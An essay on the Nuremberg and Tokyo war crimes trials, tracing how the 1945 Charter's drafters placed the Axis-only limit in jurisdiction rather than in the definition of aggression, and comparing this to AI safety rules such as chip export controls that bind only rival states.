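# Victor's justice in the postwar trials and AI safety rules that bind only rivals

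## The postwar trials, the charge of victor's justice and today's AI rules

Victor's justice is the complaint that the winners of a war punish the losers under rules they do not apply to themselves. Critics have made it most often about two courts that the Allies set up after the Second World War, one at Nuremberg for the leaders of Nazi Germany and one at Tokyo for the leaders of Japan. Both courts convicted men of waging aggressive war, which no international court had done before, and both tried only people from the defeated side. People now make a similar complaint about artificial intelligence, because some of the safety rules that governments and companies propose would restrict only their rivals.

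### The two tribunals

In London on 8 August 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France agreed to try the major war criminals of the European Axis, the German-led alliance. An attached Charter set out the court's powers and the crimes it could punish. Each of the four countries supplied a judge and a team of prosecutors. The trial at Nuremberg ran from 20 November 1945 to 1 October 1946. The prosecutors had indicted 24 men. Based on the outcomes listed in *The Nuremberg Trial and the Tokyo War Crimes Trials (1945–1948)*, by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, the judges convicted 19 and acquitted three, one man killed himself before the trial, and another was too ill to face it.

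Unlike the Nuremberg court, the Tokyo court was created by a proclamation, which General Douglas MacArthur, commander of the occupation of Japan, issued in January 1946. Its charter defined the crimes in almost the same words as Nuremberg's. Eleven Allied countries each sent a judge, and the court sat from May 1946 to November 1948. Two of the 28 defendants died during the trial. The judges dropped the case against a third because he was mentally unfit, and found the other 25 guilty.

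Both charters listed three crimes. War crimes were breaches of the existing laws of war, such as murdering prisoners or killing hostages. Crimes against humanity covered the murder, extermination or enslavement of civilians, even where local law allowed it. Crimes against peace, which lawyers now call the crime of aggression, meant planning, starting or waging a war of aggression or a war in breach of treaties, or conspiring to do so.

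The Allied governments, especially the United States, cared most about prosecuting crimes against peace, because they hoped a conviction would deter future aggressors. *The Case against the Accused* (Totani, 2010) shows how far this priority shaped the Tokyo trial. The charter required a charge of crimes against peace but left charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity optional, and 36 of the 55 counts concerned crimes against peace. Joseph Keenan, the chief prosecutor, proposed shortening or dropping the evidence of atrocities to save time, and gave way only when his colleagues from other Allied countries objected.

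Crimes against peace was the newest of the charges at Nuremberg. Robert Jackson, who led the American prosecution, opened his case by calling it "the first trial in history for crimes against the peace of the world", according to the National WWII Museum. Henry Stimson, US Secretary of War until 1945, was one of the trial's firmest defenders, but in *The Nuremberg Trial* (1947) he granted that until after the First World War any legal judgment against a war-maker "would have been absurd". He thought the trial's honest critics objected mainly to this charge and were hardly troubled by the charge of war crimes.

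The judges themselves seem to have felt this difficulty. At Nuremberg, in a passage that *Defining International Aggression* reprints, they called starting a war of aggression "the supreme international crime". Yet they hanged no one for that crime alone. Every man they hanged had also committed war crimes or crimes against humanity, and Rudolf Hess, who went to prison for life, was, according to Stimson, the only defendant punished solely for aggressive war. The Tokyo judges convicted all but one of their defendants of crimes against peace but, as Totani notes, sentenced to death only those guilty of war crimes. William Webb, the Australian who presided at Tokyo, explained that when the defendants went to war, the world did not generally regard aggression as something a court could try.

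### A law made after the act

Webb's reason was close to what the defence had argued from the start. According to Sellars's *The Defence Response to the 'Crimes against Peace' Charge*, the German lawyers jointly submitted a motion against the charge the day before the Nuremberg trial opened. They wrote that public opinion might demand that those who start unjust wars answer for it, but international law did not yet do so. When the League of Nations, the interwar forerunner of the United Nations, had condemned a use of force, it had condemned the state and had never thought of trying the statesmen and generals behind it. The lawyers argued that the Allies were therefore imposing "a penal law enacted only after the crime", usually called an *ex post facto*, or retroactive, law.

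The judges rejected the motion and answered its argument in their judgment. The International Military Tribunal (1946) held that it did not strictly need to decide the point, because the Charter bound it. It added that the ban on retroactive punishment is a principle of justice, and that punishing men who attacked their neighbours in defiance of treaties, and must have known they were doing wrong, does not violate it. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, the signatories, including Germany and Japan, had renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". The judges reasoned that a war that breaks the Pact is illegal, so those who plan one commit a crime. The Pact did not mention crimes, penalties or courts, but neither did the Hague Convention of 1907 on the conduct of war, and military courts had for years punished soldiers for breaking its rules.

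The Hague comparison is probably the best of these arguments, but it leaves a gap. As the judges observed, many of the Hague prohibitions had been enforced long before 1907, so the Convention partly wrote down existing practice. There was no practice of trying leaders for starting wars before the Pact. Sellars adds that Frank Kellogg, the American Secretary of State after whom the Pact was partly named, had insisted on keeping the word "aggression" out of it, and that neither the text nor the letters around it contained any hint of punishing individuals. In her account, the British prosecutors deliberately conflated the idea that a war is unlawful with the idea that it is a crime.

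Stimson defended the charge differently, arguing that international law grows case by case, as English common law did. He reasoned that there must once have been a first murder trial, at which the tribe replaced the victim's family as judge, and that the killer could not complain that nobody had tried a murderer before. Accepting this argument means accepting that a court may turn a shared moral conviction into a criminal offence, which the defence denied.

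### A law for one side

Victor's justice is a separate complaint. In October 1945, a month before the first trial opened, Time's *Victor's Law* pointed out that any victor might find comparable crimes in the policies of any country it had beaten. Belgion (1949) used the English phrase as the title of a book on Nuremberg, *Victors' justice*, a rewriting of one he had published in England in 1947. Writers often credit the phrase to the historian Richard Minear, whose *Victors' Justice* (1971) gave the first comprehensive account of the Tokyo trial in English. Published at the height of the Vietnam War, the book linked the thinking behind the trial to American policy in Vietnam.

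Retroactivity (applying a rule made after the act) and victor's justice (applying a rule only to the losers) can each occur without the other. The law of war crimes was old in 1945, and Germany had written most of it into its own law, so the defendants could hardly claim they had no warning, but they could still object that the court tried only one side's crimes. If the Allies had instead set up a court to try every leader who had started a war since 1928, including the Soviet leaders who attacked Finland in 1939, the law against starting wars would have been just as new, but the charge of victor's justice would have been much weaker.

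The charge of crimes against peace drew complaints both that it was retroactive and that it applied to only one side, which is perhaps why people so often treat the two complaints as one. Retroactivity stops being a problem with time, because anyone who breaks a published rule later has had notice of it, but a rule that applies to only one side can stay that way for a century.

Stimson acknowledged that there had been culpable offenders in other nations that joined "in the brutal business of aggression", but argued that "the sins of others do not make the Nazi leaders less guilty". This is a good reply to a defendant who wants to go free, but a much weaker one to a bystander who accepts the verdict and asks why nobody else stood trial.

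The defendant's version of the complaint is known as *tu quoque* ("you too"), the claim that the accuser did the same thing. Logicians class it as a fallacy because the accuser's hypocrisy does not make the accusation false. *Between show-trials and Utopia* (2019), a study of the plea in international courts, reports the received view that no court has ever accepted it. This is nearly right, but in one of the later American trials at Nuremberg, the judges treated the Allies' own use of German prisoners to build field positions as a mitigating factor, though not a defence, for a German general who had used prisoners in the same way. Courts have continued to reject the plea as a defence. In a 2009 appeal, recorded in the *tu quoque* entry of the IRMCT's database of United Nations tribunal rulings, the judges repeated that it cannot justify a serious violation of humanitarian law. *Between show-trials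 and Utopia* agrees that the plea is legally void but warns courts against ignoring the underlying grievance, since a defendant who airs it well can make the whole proceeding look like a show trial.

Ben Blakeney, a defence lawyer at Tokyo, made a cleverer form of the argument. He began to list the occasions on which the Pact's main signatories had broken it. Webb, on the bench, assumed he meant that the Pact had lapsed through disuse, but Blakeney replied that it was fully in force. Sellars reports his argument as being that if the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had done these things, they could not be criminal aggression. In an ordinary *tu quoque* defence, the defendant asks the court to overlook a crime because the accuser is also guilty. Blakeney instead used the accusers' conduct as evidence of what the law had meant all along, which is not a fallacy when the dispute is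 about whether the act was a crime at all.

### Four places where a rule can be one-sided

The charge that a rule binds only the other side is rather vague, because a rule can spare its authors in at least four ways, and each needs a different fix.

The way a rule defines the forbidden act may limit whom it binds. For example, a town council made up of restaurant owners might ban the sale of hot food from carts. The ban would name nobody, but restaurants could serve dinner without breaking it.

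The one-sidedness may lie in the jurisdiction, meaning whose cases a court or panel can hear. For example, a company might forbid bullying by all employees but give its complaints panel power only over staff below the rank of director. A director who bullies breaks the rule, but the panel can't hear the case. Similarly, the Nuremberg Charter described aggression in general terms but gave the court power only over people who had acted for the European Axis.

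An exemption excuses certain people or uses from a rule that would otherwise cover them, as when a city lets police cars exceed the speed limit. Exemptions often have good reasons, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when one has grown too wide. The Kellogg-Briand Pact had some very wide exemptions. Sellars describes a British note of May 1928 that kept "certain regions of the world" outside the Pact on grounds of self-defence. Britain never publicly identified the regions, but an internal Foreign Office memorandum listed Egypt, Iraq, Persia and Afghanistan among them. Kellogg maintained that each nation alone could judge when it needed to fight in self-defence, and he let other governments know that American self-defence included Latin America.

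Finally, the limit may lie in enforcement. A landlord who lives in his own building bans noise after eleven for everyone, including himself. He can take a fine out of a tenant's deposit, but he has paid no deposit from which anyone could fine him.

Confusing the definition of the crime with the limit on the court leads to bad arguments on both sides. A critic who says the Allies defined aggression as something only the Axis could commit is wrong about the final Charter. A defender who replies that the definition was general is right, but that reply doesn't address the fact that the court could try only people who had acted for the Axis. With AI rules too, it helps to identify the one-sided part before deciding whether it is objectionable. A rule is reciprocal if it has no such part and places the same duty on the people who wrote it as on everyone else.

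### Frontier AI and the chips it runs on

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which can write, program and reason across many subjects. As of December 2026, the United States leads in building them, followed by China. Developers train such a model by running enormous quantities of data through many thousands of specialised chips, often for months. They then need more chips to run the finished model for users.

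Governments that want to slow a rival's AI development have few options besides restricting chips. Research ideas spread through papers and people, and anyone who has a finished model's file can copy it. Advanced chips are physical goods that only a handful of companies can make, so a state with influence over those companies can stop the chips at the factory or the border. Washington does this through export controls, laws that forbid the sale of certain goods to named countries. These controls only partly hold a rival back. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), US-led restrictions keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips, but Chinese models have still made major advances.

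The same report, from September 2026, describes an essay that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had just published calling for slower AI development on safety grounds, a policy known as pacing. Amodei wanted the United States to keep its chip restrictions on China, but he also wrote that pacing the technology worldwide would require China's cooperation. A slowdown that both countries accepted would be a reciprocal rule, whereas the chip restrictions bind only China. China has accused the United States of suppressing Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

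That accusation resembles the old charge of victor's justice, but the comparison is an inference that has to be tested. It depends on whether AI safety rules aimed at rival developers or adversary states are one-sided in the same respect as the rules of 1945, and whether they face the same problems of enforcement and acceptance. The lawyers at Nuremberg and Tokyo were arguing about wars already fought, while most AI rules apply to future conduct, so the objection to retroactive law mostly falls away and selective law becomes the main objection. An export ban also withholds a good, whereas the tribunals punished crimes. And the Nuremberg judges traced their Charter to the lawmaking power of the countries to which Germany had surrendered unconditionally, but nobody writing AI rules can claim that source of authority.

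## How the 1945 Charter limited the crime to the Axis side

The four governments that wrote the Nuremberg Charter agreed from the start that their court would try only people from the Axis side. For two weeks in the summer of 1945, they argued over whether the Charter should make aggressive war criminal in general and restrict only whom the court could try, or define the crime itself as something the Axis had done.

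The delegates met in London from 26 June to 8 August. Jackson spoke for the United States, and Sir David Maxwell Fyfe, the British Attorney General, chaired most of the sessions. The Soviet Union sent General Iona Nikitchenko, vice-president of its Supreme Court, and Aron Trainin, a law professor who had written a book on international crimes. France sent Robert Falco, a judge of its highest court, and André Gros, a scholar of international law. Jackson (1949) published the drafts and minutes in *Report of Robert H. Jackson*, so the record comes from one of the parties. He warned in the preface that the delegates also held many private conversations. But the drafts are dated, and readers can compare them word by word.

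### From a general crime to an Axis crime

*Draft of Agreement and Charter, Reported by Drafting Subcommittee* (11 July 1945) included "Launching a war of aggression" in Article 6, its list of acts that would count as "criminal violations of International Law". The article named no country. The Axis appeared only in the agreement's title and in the Charter's first article, which set up the court. So a general definition of the crime had been drafted well before the argument began.

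The definition first mentioned the Axis in a French draft of 19 July, which gave the court power over anyone who had directed the Axis policy of aggression and domination, in breach of treaties and international law. The French used the phrase "carried out by the European Axis Powers" four days before it appeared in a Soviet text. In his preface, Jackson blames the Soviet delegation for the idea, which is fair only in that the Soviets fought for it.

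Gros wrote it this way because he did not believe that starting a war of aggression was yet a crime for any individual. He thought that a state that started one had to repair the damage and that its leaders deserved moral and political blame, but not that they were criminals under existing law. He expected the German lawyers to cite a report to the 1919 Peace Conference and the views of two Americans, Robert Lansing and James Brown Scott, who had found no legal basis for prosecuting the men behind the First World War. His draft therefore started from acts that everybody accepted were crimes, such as atrocities against civilians, and traced responsibility up to the people whose policy had led to them. Because the draft described one particular past policy, it probably seemed natural to add whose policy it was.

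Fyfe asked Gros how, if a state's war was a crime and 15 or 20 people had brought it about, those people could not be responsible. Gros answered that he would like them to be, but that this was not international law. On 23 July he called the proposed declaration of criminality "a creation by four people who are just four individuals".

Nikitchenko liked the French draft for a different reason. He thought the delegates should provide for the trial of people who had already committed crimes, not future criminals, and he praised the French wording because it applied only to the guilty. The Soviet draft of 23 July kept the phrase in its first crime, "Aggression against or domination over other nations carried out by the European Axis".

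Jackson found several faults in the French draft on 19 July, but the minutes for that day record no complaint from him about the Axis phrase. He had either missed it or not yet decided to oppose it.

### Jackson's objection

By his own record, Jackson broke the Soviet clause into its elements on 23 July 1945 and objected to the second, which required that the Axis had carried out the aggression. He said this requirement had no place in any definition. If certain breaches of treaties are crimes, he argued, "they are crimes whether the United States does them or whether Germany does them". He said his government would not lay down a rule against others that it was unwilling to have applied to itself.

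Fyfe did not see the difficulty, because the trial covered only Axis criminals and he thought nobody could later call it discriminatory to limit the definition to them. Trainin denied that the clause excused anyone. He said aggression was impermissible for every power, but this court existed to try the Axis and it was natural for the text to mention that. Jackson agreed about the court's purpose but still objected to limiting the definition. "If it is a good rule of law, it should bind us all," he said, and if not, they should not use it at this trial.

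Trainin had a point. A law against theft by soldiers does not make theft by civilians legal, and a charter against Axis aggression need not excuse aggression by others. But the comparison works only because theft by civilians is already a crime. If Gros was right that no individual had ever committed a crime by starting a war, the Charter would be creating a new crime, and if it did so only for Axis leaders, all other leaders would remain as free to start wars as before. The fairness of the Soviet clause therefore depended on whether the crime already existed, which the delegates never agreed on.

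Nikitchenko was also less careful than Trainin. On 25 July he asked whether the others meant to condemn aggression in general or only the aggressions the Nazis had started in this war. He said a general definition "would not be agreeable".

Jackson had already suggested a solution on 24 July. Replying to a British redraft that kept the Axis phrase in its clause on aggression, he proposed an opening paragraph giving the court power only over people who had committed the crimes on behalf of the Axis. They could then "keep the idea of a limitation, but not in the definition". The American draft of the next day did this. Gros said that Jackson's argument about fairness had convinced him, and offered his own opening sentence. Fyfe assured Nikitchenko that the new wording would confine the trial to the Axis as clearly as words could. Nikitchenko still worried that "shall be deemed" applied to the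 future, and Fyfe explained that "shall" in an English statute expresses obligation, not tense.

The conference then stopped for a week. Jackson flew to Potsdam, where the Allied heads of government were meeting, and Churchill's government lost the British election, so Fyfe lost his post. When Jackson returned on 28 July, Sir Thomas Barnes, a senior British government lawyer, gave him two versions of the article, both reprinted in *Revised Definition of "Crimes", Prepared by British Delegation* (1945). The first made "Initiation of war of aggression against other nations" a crime and did not mention the Axis. The French had accepted this version, but the Soviets had rejected it.

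Barnes had written the second because the Soviet delegation insisted on it. It named the European Axis three times. One mention was clumsily placed at the end of the clause on aggression, so a reader could apply it to the whole clause or only to the last item, a conspiracy to dominate other nations.

*Revised Definition of "Crimes", Submitted by American Delegation* (1945) contains Jackson's answer, in two drafts and a covering note. The draft of 30 July put the limit in a separate paragraph, which allowed the court to try "only those who acted in aid of the European Axis Powers", and then defined the crimes in general terms. In the note, dated 31 July, Jackson accepted that the court's jurisdiction covered only the Axis but wrote that the definition of a crime could not "be made to depend on which nation commits the act". He was unwilling to charge a German official with an act that would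 not be a crime if an American official did it, and he thought that "no one will respect any conviction that rests on such a legal foundation".

### The session of 2 August

The delegates were under pressure to finish. In a paper put to the foreign ministers at Potsdam on 30 July, the three governments hoped for "speedy agreement" in London (Department of State, 1945). A week earlier, Jackson had told the London conference that he would rather see it fail than give up the American position.

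The delegates agreed on the limit in a few lines of conversation. *Minutes of Conference Session of August 2, 1945* (1945) shows the new British chairman, Lord Chancellor Jowitt, opening the discussion of Article 6 about fifteen minutes before he had to leave. Nikitchenko had only small objections to the list of crimes, but he thought "acted in aid" was too indefinite and might miss the people who had organised the crimes. He proposed that the court should try persons "acting in the interests of the European Axis Powers". Jowitt was prepared to accept that, Jackson said it sounded all right to him, and Falco agreed for France. Gros, who had raised most of the doubts, was away in Paris. Nikitchenko had given way on his own responsibility and still needed instructions from Moscow, but he signed on 8 August.

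The change from "in aid of" to "in the interests of" may have been as innocent as he made it sound. An unfriendly reader could have said that the Soviet Union had itself acted "in aid of" Germany, since it had a pact with Germany and supplied it with raw materials until June 1941, but nothing in the minutes suggests that anyone had this in mind.

The table compares the main versions. The two drafts that Barnes handed over appear under the dates written on them.

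| Date (1945) | Draft | How it describes the act | Where the Axis limit stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Subcommittee | "Launching a war of aggression" | Title and Article 1 |
| 19 July | French | "the policy of aggression" | In the definition |
| 23 July | Soviet | "Aggression against or domination over other nations" | In the definition |
| 25 July | American | "Launching a war of aggression" | In the sentence on the court's power |
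| 26 July | British, accepted by the French | "Initiation of war of aggression" | Nowhere in Article 6 |
| 27 July | British, to meet Soviet views | "Initiation of a war of aggression" | In the definition, and before and after it |
| 30 July | American | "Initiation of a war of aggression" | In a separate paragraph on the court's power |
| 8 August | Signed Charter | "planning, preparation, initiation or waging of a war of aggression" | In the sentence on the court's power |

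No delegate objected to limiting the court to people who had acted for the Axis, and from 19 July onwards none suggested that it should be able to try anyone else. Article 1 of the *Charter of the International Military Tribunal* (1945) had a similar limit, since it set up the court to punish the "major war criminals of the European Axis".

### What each delegation wanted

Jackson's principle suited the United States. He explained on 25 July that his country had begun helping Germany's enemies when Germany had not attacked it. Under the traditional law of neutrality, a country outside a war was not supposed to favour one side. The Roosevelt government had openly sent supplies under the lend-lease programme and given Britain destroyers in exchange for bases. It defended this aid by arguing that Germany's war was illegal from the first day, as Jackson had argued publicly when he was Attorney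 General. If the Charter did not call the war a crime, part of American policy would look unlawful in hindsight.

A general rule also exposed the United States to little risk. Jackson told the others that his country was so far from the war and joined it so late that he was not at all worried about countercharges. He could also walk away from the talks, because the Americans held most of the prisoners. He offered to recommend handing the prisoners to the other three governments, holding separate trials, or leaving the whole matter to the politicians at Potsdam.

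Jackson was less of a universalist about crimes against humanity. He wanted the court to deal with atrocities inside Germany only where they formed part of the plan for an illegal war. He said that how a government treated its own people was not ordinarily anyone else's business, and he mentioned "some regrettable circumstances at times in our own country" when minorities were treated unfairly. Gros disliked the restriction because states had been intervening on behalf of persecuted minorities for a century. The signed Charter kept a version of it, covering persecution only in connection with another crime that the court could try. This limit is part of the crime's definition. Like the restaurant owners' ban on food carts, it names nobody, but it exempts a government that persecutes a minority in peacetime.

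Jackson's draft of 25 July also left out the destruction of towns and villages. He had seen what was left of German towns and thought the subject would invite "recriminations" that would not help the trial. By 31 July he had put it back, and it stayed in the Charter.

The French had lived under occupation and cared most about what the occupiers had done. In Gros's view, the Americans wanted to win the case by showing that the war was illegal, while the French wanted to show that the Nazis were bandits. He doubted that anyone could have set up a court for German ministers who had started a war but committed no atrocities. He feared the public's reaction more than the lawyers'. He thought people would accept a trial if the victors openly decided to judge the vanquished, but would conclude that the result was fixed if the victors first announced a new law against starting wars.

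The Soviet delegation wanted punishment and thought there was little left to prove. Nikitchenko relied on the Moscow Declaration of 1943, in which the Allies had promised to punish the major criminals by joint decision. He said that the guilt of the Nazi leaders "has already been established" and that the court had only to determine each man's share of it and set the sentence. He therefore saw little point in drafting a general law. Such a law might also prove awkward later, but he did not give that as a reason.

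Fyfe wanted an agreement and a Charter that settled the law so that the judges could not reopen it. He was particularly worried that someone as senior as Joachim von Ribbentrop, Hitler's foreign minister, might escape by claiming he had been unable to resist Hitler. He defended the Soviet wording one day and helped to replace it two days later, which suggests that he did not much care where the Axis limit went.

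### Two omissions

The Charter as signed makes aggression a crime but does not define it. Jackson had proposed a definition on 19 July, under which the aggressor would be the first state to declare war, invade another state, attack its territory, ships or aircraft, blockade its coast, or support armed bands against it. No political, military or economic grievance would excuse these acts, though a state could still defend itself or help a victim of aggression. Jackson based the wording on 1933 non-aggression treaties to which the Soviet Union was a party.

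He wanted to keep the causes of the war out of the courtroom. He had read captured German Foreign Office papers and repeatedly found the claim that enemies had encircled Germany and left it no choice. He thought a British or American judge would let the defendants argue this unless the Charter ruled it out. Fyfe expected the Germans to say that they had invaded Norway to forestall a British move there, and he thought that raising Norway without a definition was "opening the door for trouble".

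Nikitchenko replied that defining aggression was a job for the United Nations and that Allied declarations had already called Axis policy aggressive, so the court did not need to consider the question. Jackson asked why, in that case, they needed a trial at all. Gros was more sympathetic but worried that the United Nations might later adopt a different definition, and that the public would dislike seeing a defence ruled out in advance. On 25 July Jackson proposed a shorter definition, which covered only declarations of war, invasions and armed attacks. Nikitchenko said that if they started on that again, "the war criminals would die of old age". The American draft of 31 July no longer included a definition.

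Self-protection may well have been part of why the Soviets resisted Jackson's definition of aggression, since a test of who moved first would have covered the Soviet attack on Finland as well as the German attack on Poland. But the French resisted the definition too, and Jackson's own motives were mixed. He said that if the trial turned to the policies of America's allies, he would withdraw and leave the argument to the governments concerned. His test would have bound every state on paper, and in this trial it would also have spared the Allies a debate about how the war began.

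In his preface, Jackson called the Charter's failure to define aggression a defect in theory that did no harm in practice, because the records of Hitler's conferences showed aggression so plainly that almost nobody at the trial denied it. This seems right about Germany, but it is less reassuring about a crime that is supposed to apply to everyone. Without a definition, whoever has a court decides what counts as aggression, and in 1945 only the victors had one.

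The definition also omitted the Kellogg-Briand Pact. Gros had suggested naming it in the article, along with a League of Nations declaration of 1927, because Germany had accepted both. Nikitchenko thought it disrespectful to tell the judges which treaties to read. The next day he added that the Soviet Union had not belonged to the League at the time, and Fyfe answered that it had joined the Pact. The American draft of 31 July named the Pact by its formal title, the General Treaty for the Renunciation of War, but on 2 August the Soviet side asked to leave it out. According to *Minutes of Conference Session of August 2, 1945*, Jowitt found the reference convenient but did not think it mattered "a bit", and Jackson thought removing it would not seriously damage the definition. In the same few minutes, the delegates renamed the offence from "the crime of war" to "crime against peace", a term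 that Jowitt took from Trainin's book.

Leaving the Pact's name out of the Charter had little legal effect, because the Charter still covered wars "in violation of international treaties" and the judges relied on the Pact anyway. But all four governments that drafted the Charter had joined the Pact on the same terms as Germany. Naming it would have shown any reader that the rule bound those governments too.

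### The Tokyo Charter and Control Council Law No. 10

Neither of the two texts that followed copied the Nuremberg wording about whom a court could try. The Tokyo Charter of January 1946 gave its court power over "Far Eastern war criminals". It did not mention Japan in that sentence or require that the accused had acted for Japan, so on paper the court might have tried an official of any country that had fought in the region. The trial stayed one-sided because MacArthur appointed the judges and the chief prosecutor, and the prosecutors charged only Japanese leaders. The Tokyo limit was therefore closer to one of enforcement than one of jurisdiction. The definition of the crime stayed general, but it now covered a "declared or undeclared" war of aggression, which suited a case against a government that had fought in China for years without declaring war.

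The four powers that jointly governed occupied Germany issued Control Council Law No. 10 in December 1945 so that each could hold further trials in its own zone. Its crimes against peace included invasions as well as wars, which could cover countries that Germany had taken without a fight. It applied to any person "without regard to nationality or the capacity in which he acted", which sounds like the most even-handed wording of the three.

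A later clause of the law, however, singled out the Axis again. It listed the ways in which someone could count as having committed a crime, such as ordering it or taking a consenting part. For crimes against peace alone, the list also included having held a high political, military or economic position in Germany or a country on its side. A general could therefore fall under the clause because of his post in Berlin, but not because of an equivalent post in Moscow, London or Washington. Of all the texts that came into force, this clause was the closest to what Jackson had refused in London.

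### How far the criticism holds

The Allies meant their court to reach only the enemy, but the Charter they signed did not define the crime as one that only the enemy could commit. The French draft of 19 July, the Soviet drafts, the British drafts of 23 and 27 July and one clause in Control Council Law No. 10 did limit the definition in that way. Jackson objected to partiality in the definition, partly on principle and partly because he expected "great criticism" if the Charter looked partial. He proposed putting the limit in a separate sentence on the court's power, and Nikitchenko supplied the final wording. The defendants would have faced much the same charge under either wording.

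A general definition could not have put an Allied leader on trial either. In *'Crimes Against Peace' and International Law*, Sellars (2013) observes that nobody could have conceived of the Nuremberg court before the D-Day landings, or founded the Tokyo court before the bombing of Hiroshima. A court that depends on military victory to exist will try people from the losing side, however well its charter defines the crime.

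The wording mattered more for later trials. Once the Axis was gone, a crime that only the Axis could commit would have applied to nobody, but a later court could adopt the Charter's definition and replace the one sentence that limited it to the Axis. Nineteen more governments joined the agreement on these terms, endorsing a general rule without putting their own officials under the court.

People who write AI rules face the same choice about where to put a limit, although this comparison is an inference from the London drafts. A ban on selling chips to a named country resembles the Soviet draft, because the country is part of the forbidden act and someone would have to rewrite the ban before it restrained anyone else. If a government instead defined a dangerous way of training AI models in general terms, but let its inspectors visit only foreign laboratories, its rule would resemble the signed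 Charter. That rule would be just as one-sided at first, but the government would have conceded that the same conduct is dangerous in its own laboratories, and its critics could hold it to that.

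## How the trials kept Allied conduct out

The Charter defined aggression broadly enough to cover some Allied acts, so defence lawyers repeatedly tried to introduce those acts as evidence. They succeeded more than critics of the trials usually acknowledge. The Nuremberg judges heard about the Soviet Union's secret agreement with Hitler, British plans to enter Norway and the American submarine campaign in the Pacific. But the judges could convict only people who had acted for the Axis, and this evidence changed very little in their judgment.

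### Judges and relevance

The four governments each appointed a judge and an alternate. A conviction needed three votes out of four, and there was no appeal. Two of the men who had negotiated the *Charter of the International Military Tribunal* in London joined the bench, Nikitchenko as the Soviet judge and Falco as the French alternate. Nikitchenko had told the London conference that the Nazi leaders' guilt was already established. In most courts a remark like that would be grounds for removing a judge, but Article 3 of the Charter barred both prosecutors and defendants from challenging the court or any of its members.

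The German lawyers challenged the tribunal anyway, in a joint motion filed on the eve of the trial. They complained, among other things, that one side in the war had written the law, brought the charges and supplied the judges. Two days later the judges replied, without disputing the complaint, that Article 3 prevented them from considering any challenge to their jurisdiction.

Unlike the Nuremberg charter, MacArthur's charter for Tokyo did not bar challenges to the judges, but the defence still could not get one removed. Defence lawyers objected to William Webb, the tribunal's president, because he had earlier investigated Japanese atrocities for the Australian government. The other judges replied that they had no power to remove him because MacArthur had appointed him.

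Article 18 of the Nuremberg Charter required the judges to "rule out irrelevant issues and statements of any kind whatsoever". Most courts have a similar rule, which would normally exclude evidence about other burglars from a burglar's trial. At Nuremberg, prosecutors could charge only people from the Axis side, so evidence about the Allies nearly always concerned people the court could not try, and the rule kept much of it out.

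Hess's lawyer, Alfred Seidl, offered quotations from foreign statesmen and economists, including Lloyd George and Keynes, to show that many people abroad had thought Germany justified in breaking the Treaty of Versailles. The judges excluded evidence of this kind. In its judgment, the International Military Tribunal said it had granted every request for witnesses and documents that it considered relevant and not repetitive. That may well be true, but the judges who decided what was relevant came from governments that the evidence might embarrass.

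### The secret protocol

On 23 August 1939, Ribbentrop and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, signed a non-aggression treaty. In a secret protocol, they also divided eastern Europe into spheres of influence, splitting Poland roughly along three rivers and putting Finland, Estonia, Latvia and part of Romania in the Soviet sphere. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September and the Soviet Union followed on 17 September.

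The prosecutors had charged Rudolf Hess with conspiring to attack Poland, which the Soviet Union, one of the prosecuting governments, had also attacked. Hess's lawyer, Alfred Seidl, therefore wanted the court to know about the secret protocol to the 1939 German-Soviet treaty, in which the two countries had agreed to divide Poland. In March 1946 he offered a sworn statement by Friedrich Gaus, a German Foreign Office lawyer who had worked on the treaty. The chief Soviet prosecutor, Roman Rudenko, objected. After a delay over translation, the judges let Seidl use the statement when he questioned Ribbentrop, who described the division of Poland from memory. In May, Seidl produced what he said was a copy of the protocol, which had come from someone on the Allied side whom he would not name. Rudenko protested that the court was there to try German war criminals, not to examine other countries'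 foreign policy. The judges refused the copy because nobody could vouch for it, but they allowed Ernst von Weizsäcker, a former state secretary at the German Foreign Office, to testify to what he remembered of the text.

Those rulings were reasonable and rather generous to the defence, but the judgment is harder to justify. The judges called the attack on Poland "most plainly an aggressive war" (International Military Tribunal, 1947) and discussed in detail Hitler's speeches, the foreign appeals to him and the failed talks of late August. They mentioned neither the secret protocol nor the Soviet invasion. Later, in explaining Germany's attack on the Soviet Union, they found that the Soviet Union had kept to the treaty of August 1939, which was true of both the public treaty and the secret protocol.

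The missing facts could not have cleared any German, because one country's invasion does not excuse another's. A later American court at Nuremberg said so openly in 1949, in the trial of Weizsäcker and 20 other senior officials. Their lawyers argued that Soviet complicity in the attack on Poland invalidated the Charter, which the Soviet Union had helped to write. The United Nations' *Historical Review of Developments relating to Aggression* (2003) reprints the judges' reply that a law remains valid even if a legislator who voted for it is later found to have broken it or planned to break it.

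This argument seems right about the defendants' guilt. It is a weaker defence of the whole arrangement, because the police can arrest a legislator who steals, but no court had power over the Soviet leaders.

### British plans for Norway

The defendants could enter a proper legal plea of self-defence over Norway. Germany had invaded Norway and Denmark on 9 April 1940, and the defendants said they had acted to forestall an Allied landing. In London, Fyfe had worried about this argument.

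The judges admitted and considered Allied papers that the Germans had later captured. These indicated a definite plan to occupy harbours and airfields in western Norway. A convoy was to leave England on 5 April, and minelaying in Norwegian waters was to start the same day. On 5 April the Allies put off the sailing until 8 April, the day before the Germans landed.

The judges then applied a strict test from the *Caroline* case, a nineteenth-century dispute between Britain and the United States. Preventive action on foreign soil is lawful only in "an instant and overwhelming necessity for self-defense", one that leaves no time to deliberate. The German records showed that the invasion of Norway fell far short of that test. Admiral Erich Raeder's memorandum of 3 October 1939 was about gaining bases and did not mention forestalling anyone. On 13 March 1940 General Alfred Jodl wrote in his diary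 that Hitler was "still looking for an excuse". Ten days later the naval staff noted that they did not expect a large British move into Norwegian waters.

Ribbentrop's evidence did not help much either. In the transcript held by the Harvard Law School Library, he testified that Hitler had told him a British landing was imminent, and that he had replied that the embassy in Oslo had reports showing no such plan. The judges acknowledged that some Germans, including the naval attaché in Oslo, believed the British were coming. But they concluded that Germany had wanted bases for attacking Britain and France, and had planned to take them long before the Allies made their own plans.

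The defence also argued that Germany's judgment about Norway had to be final, because many countries had joined the Kellogg-Briand Pact on the understanding that each would judge for itself when it needed to fight in self-defence. The International Military Tribunal answered that such a claim "must ultimately be subject to investigation and adjudication" if anyone was ever to enforce international law. This contradicted what Kellogg had told other governments. On its face, it also applied to Britain's reserved regions and to American claims about Latin America as much as to Germany, but nobody had set up a court that could investigate the British and American claims.

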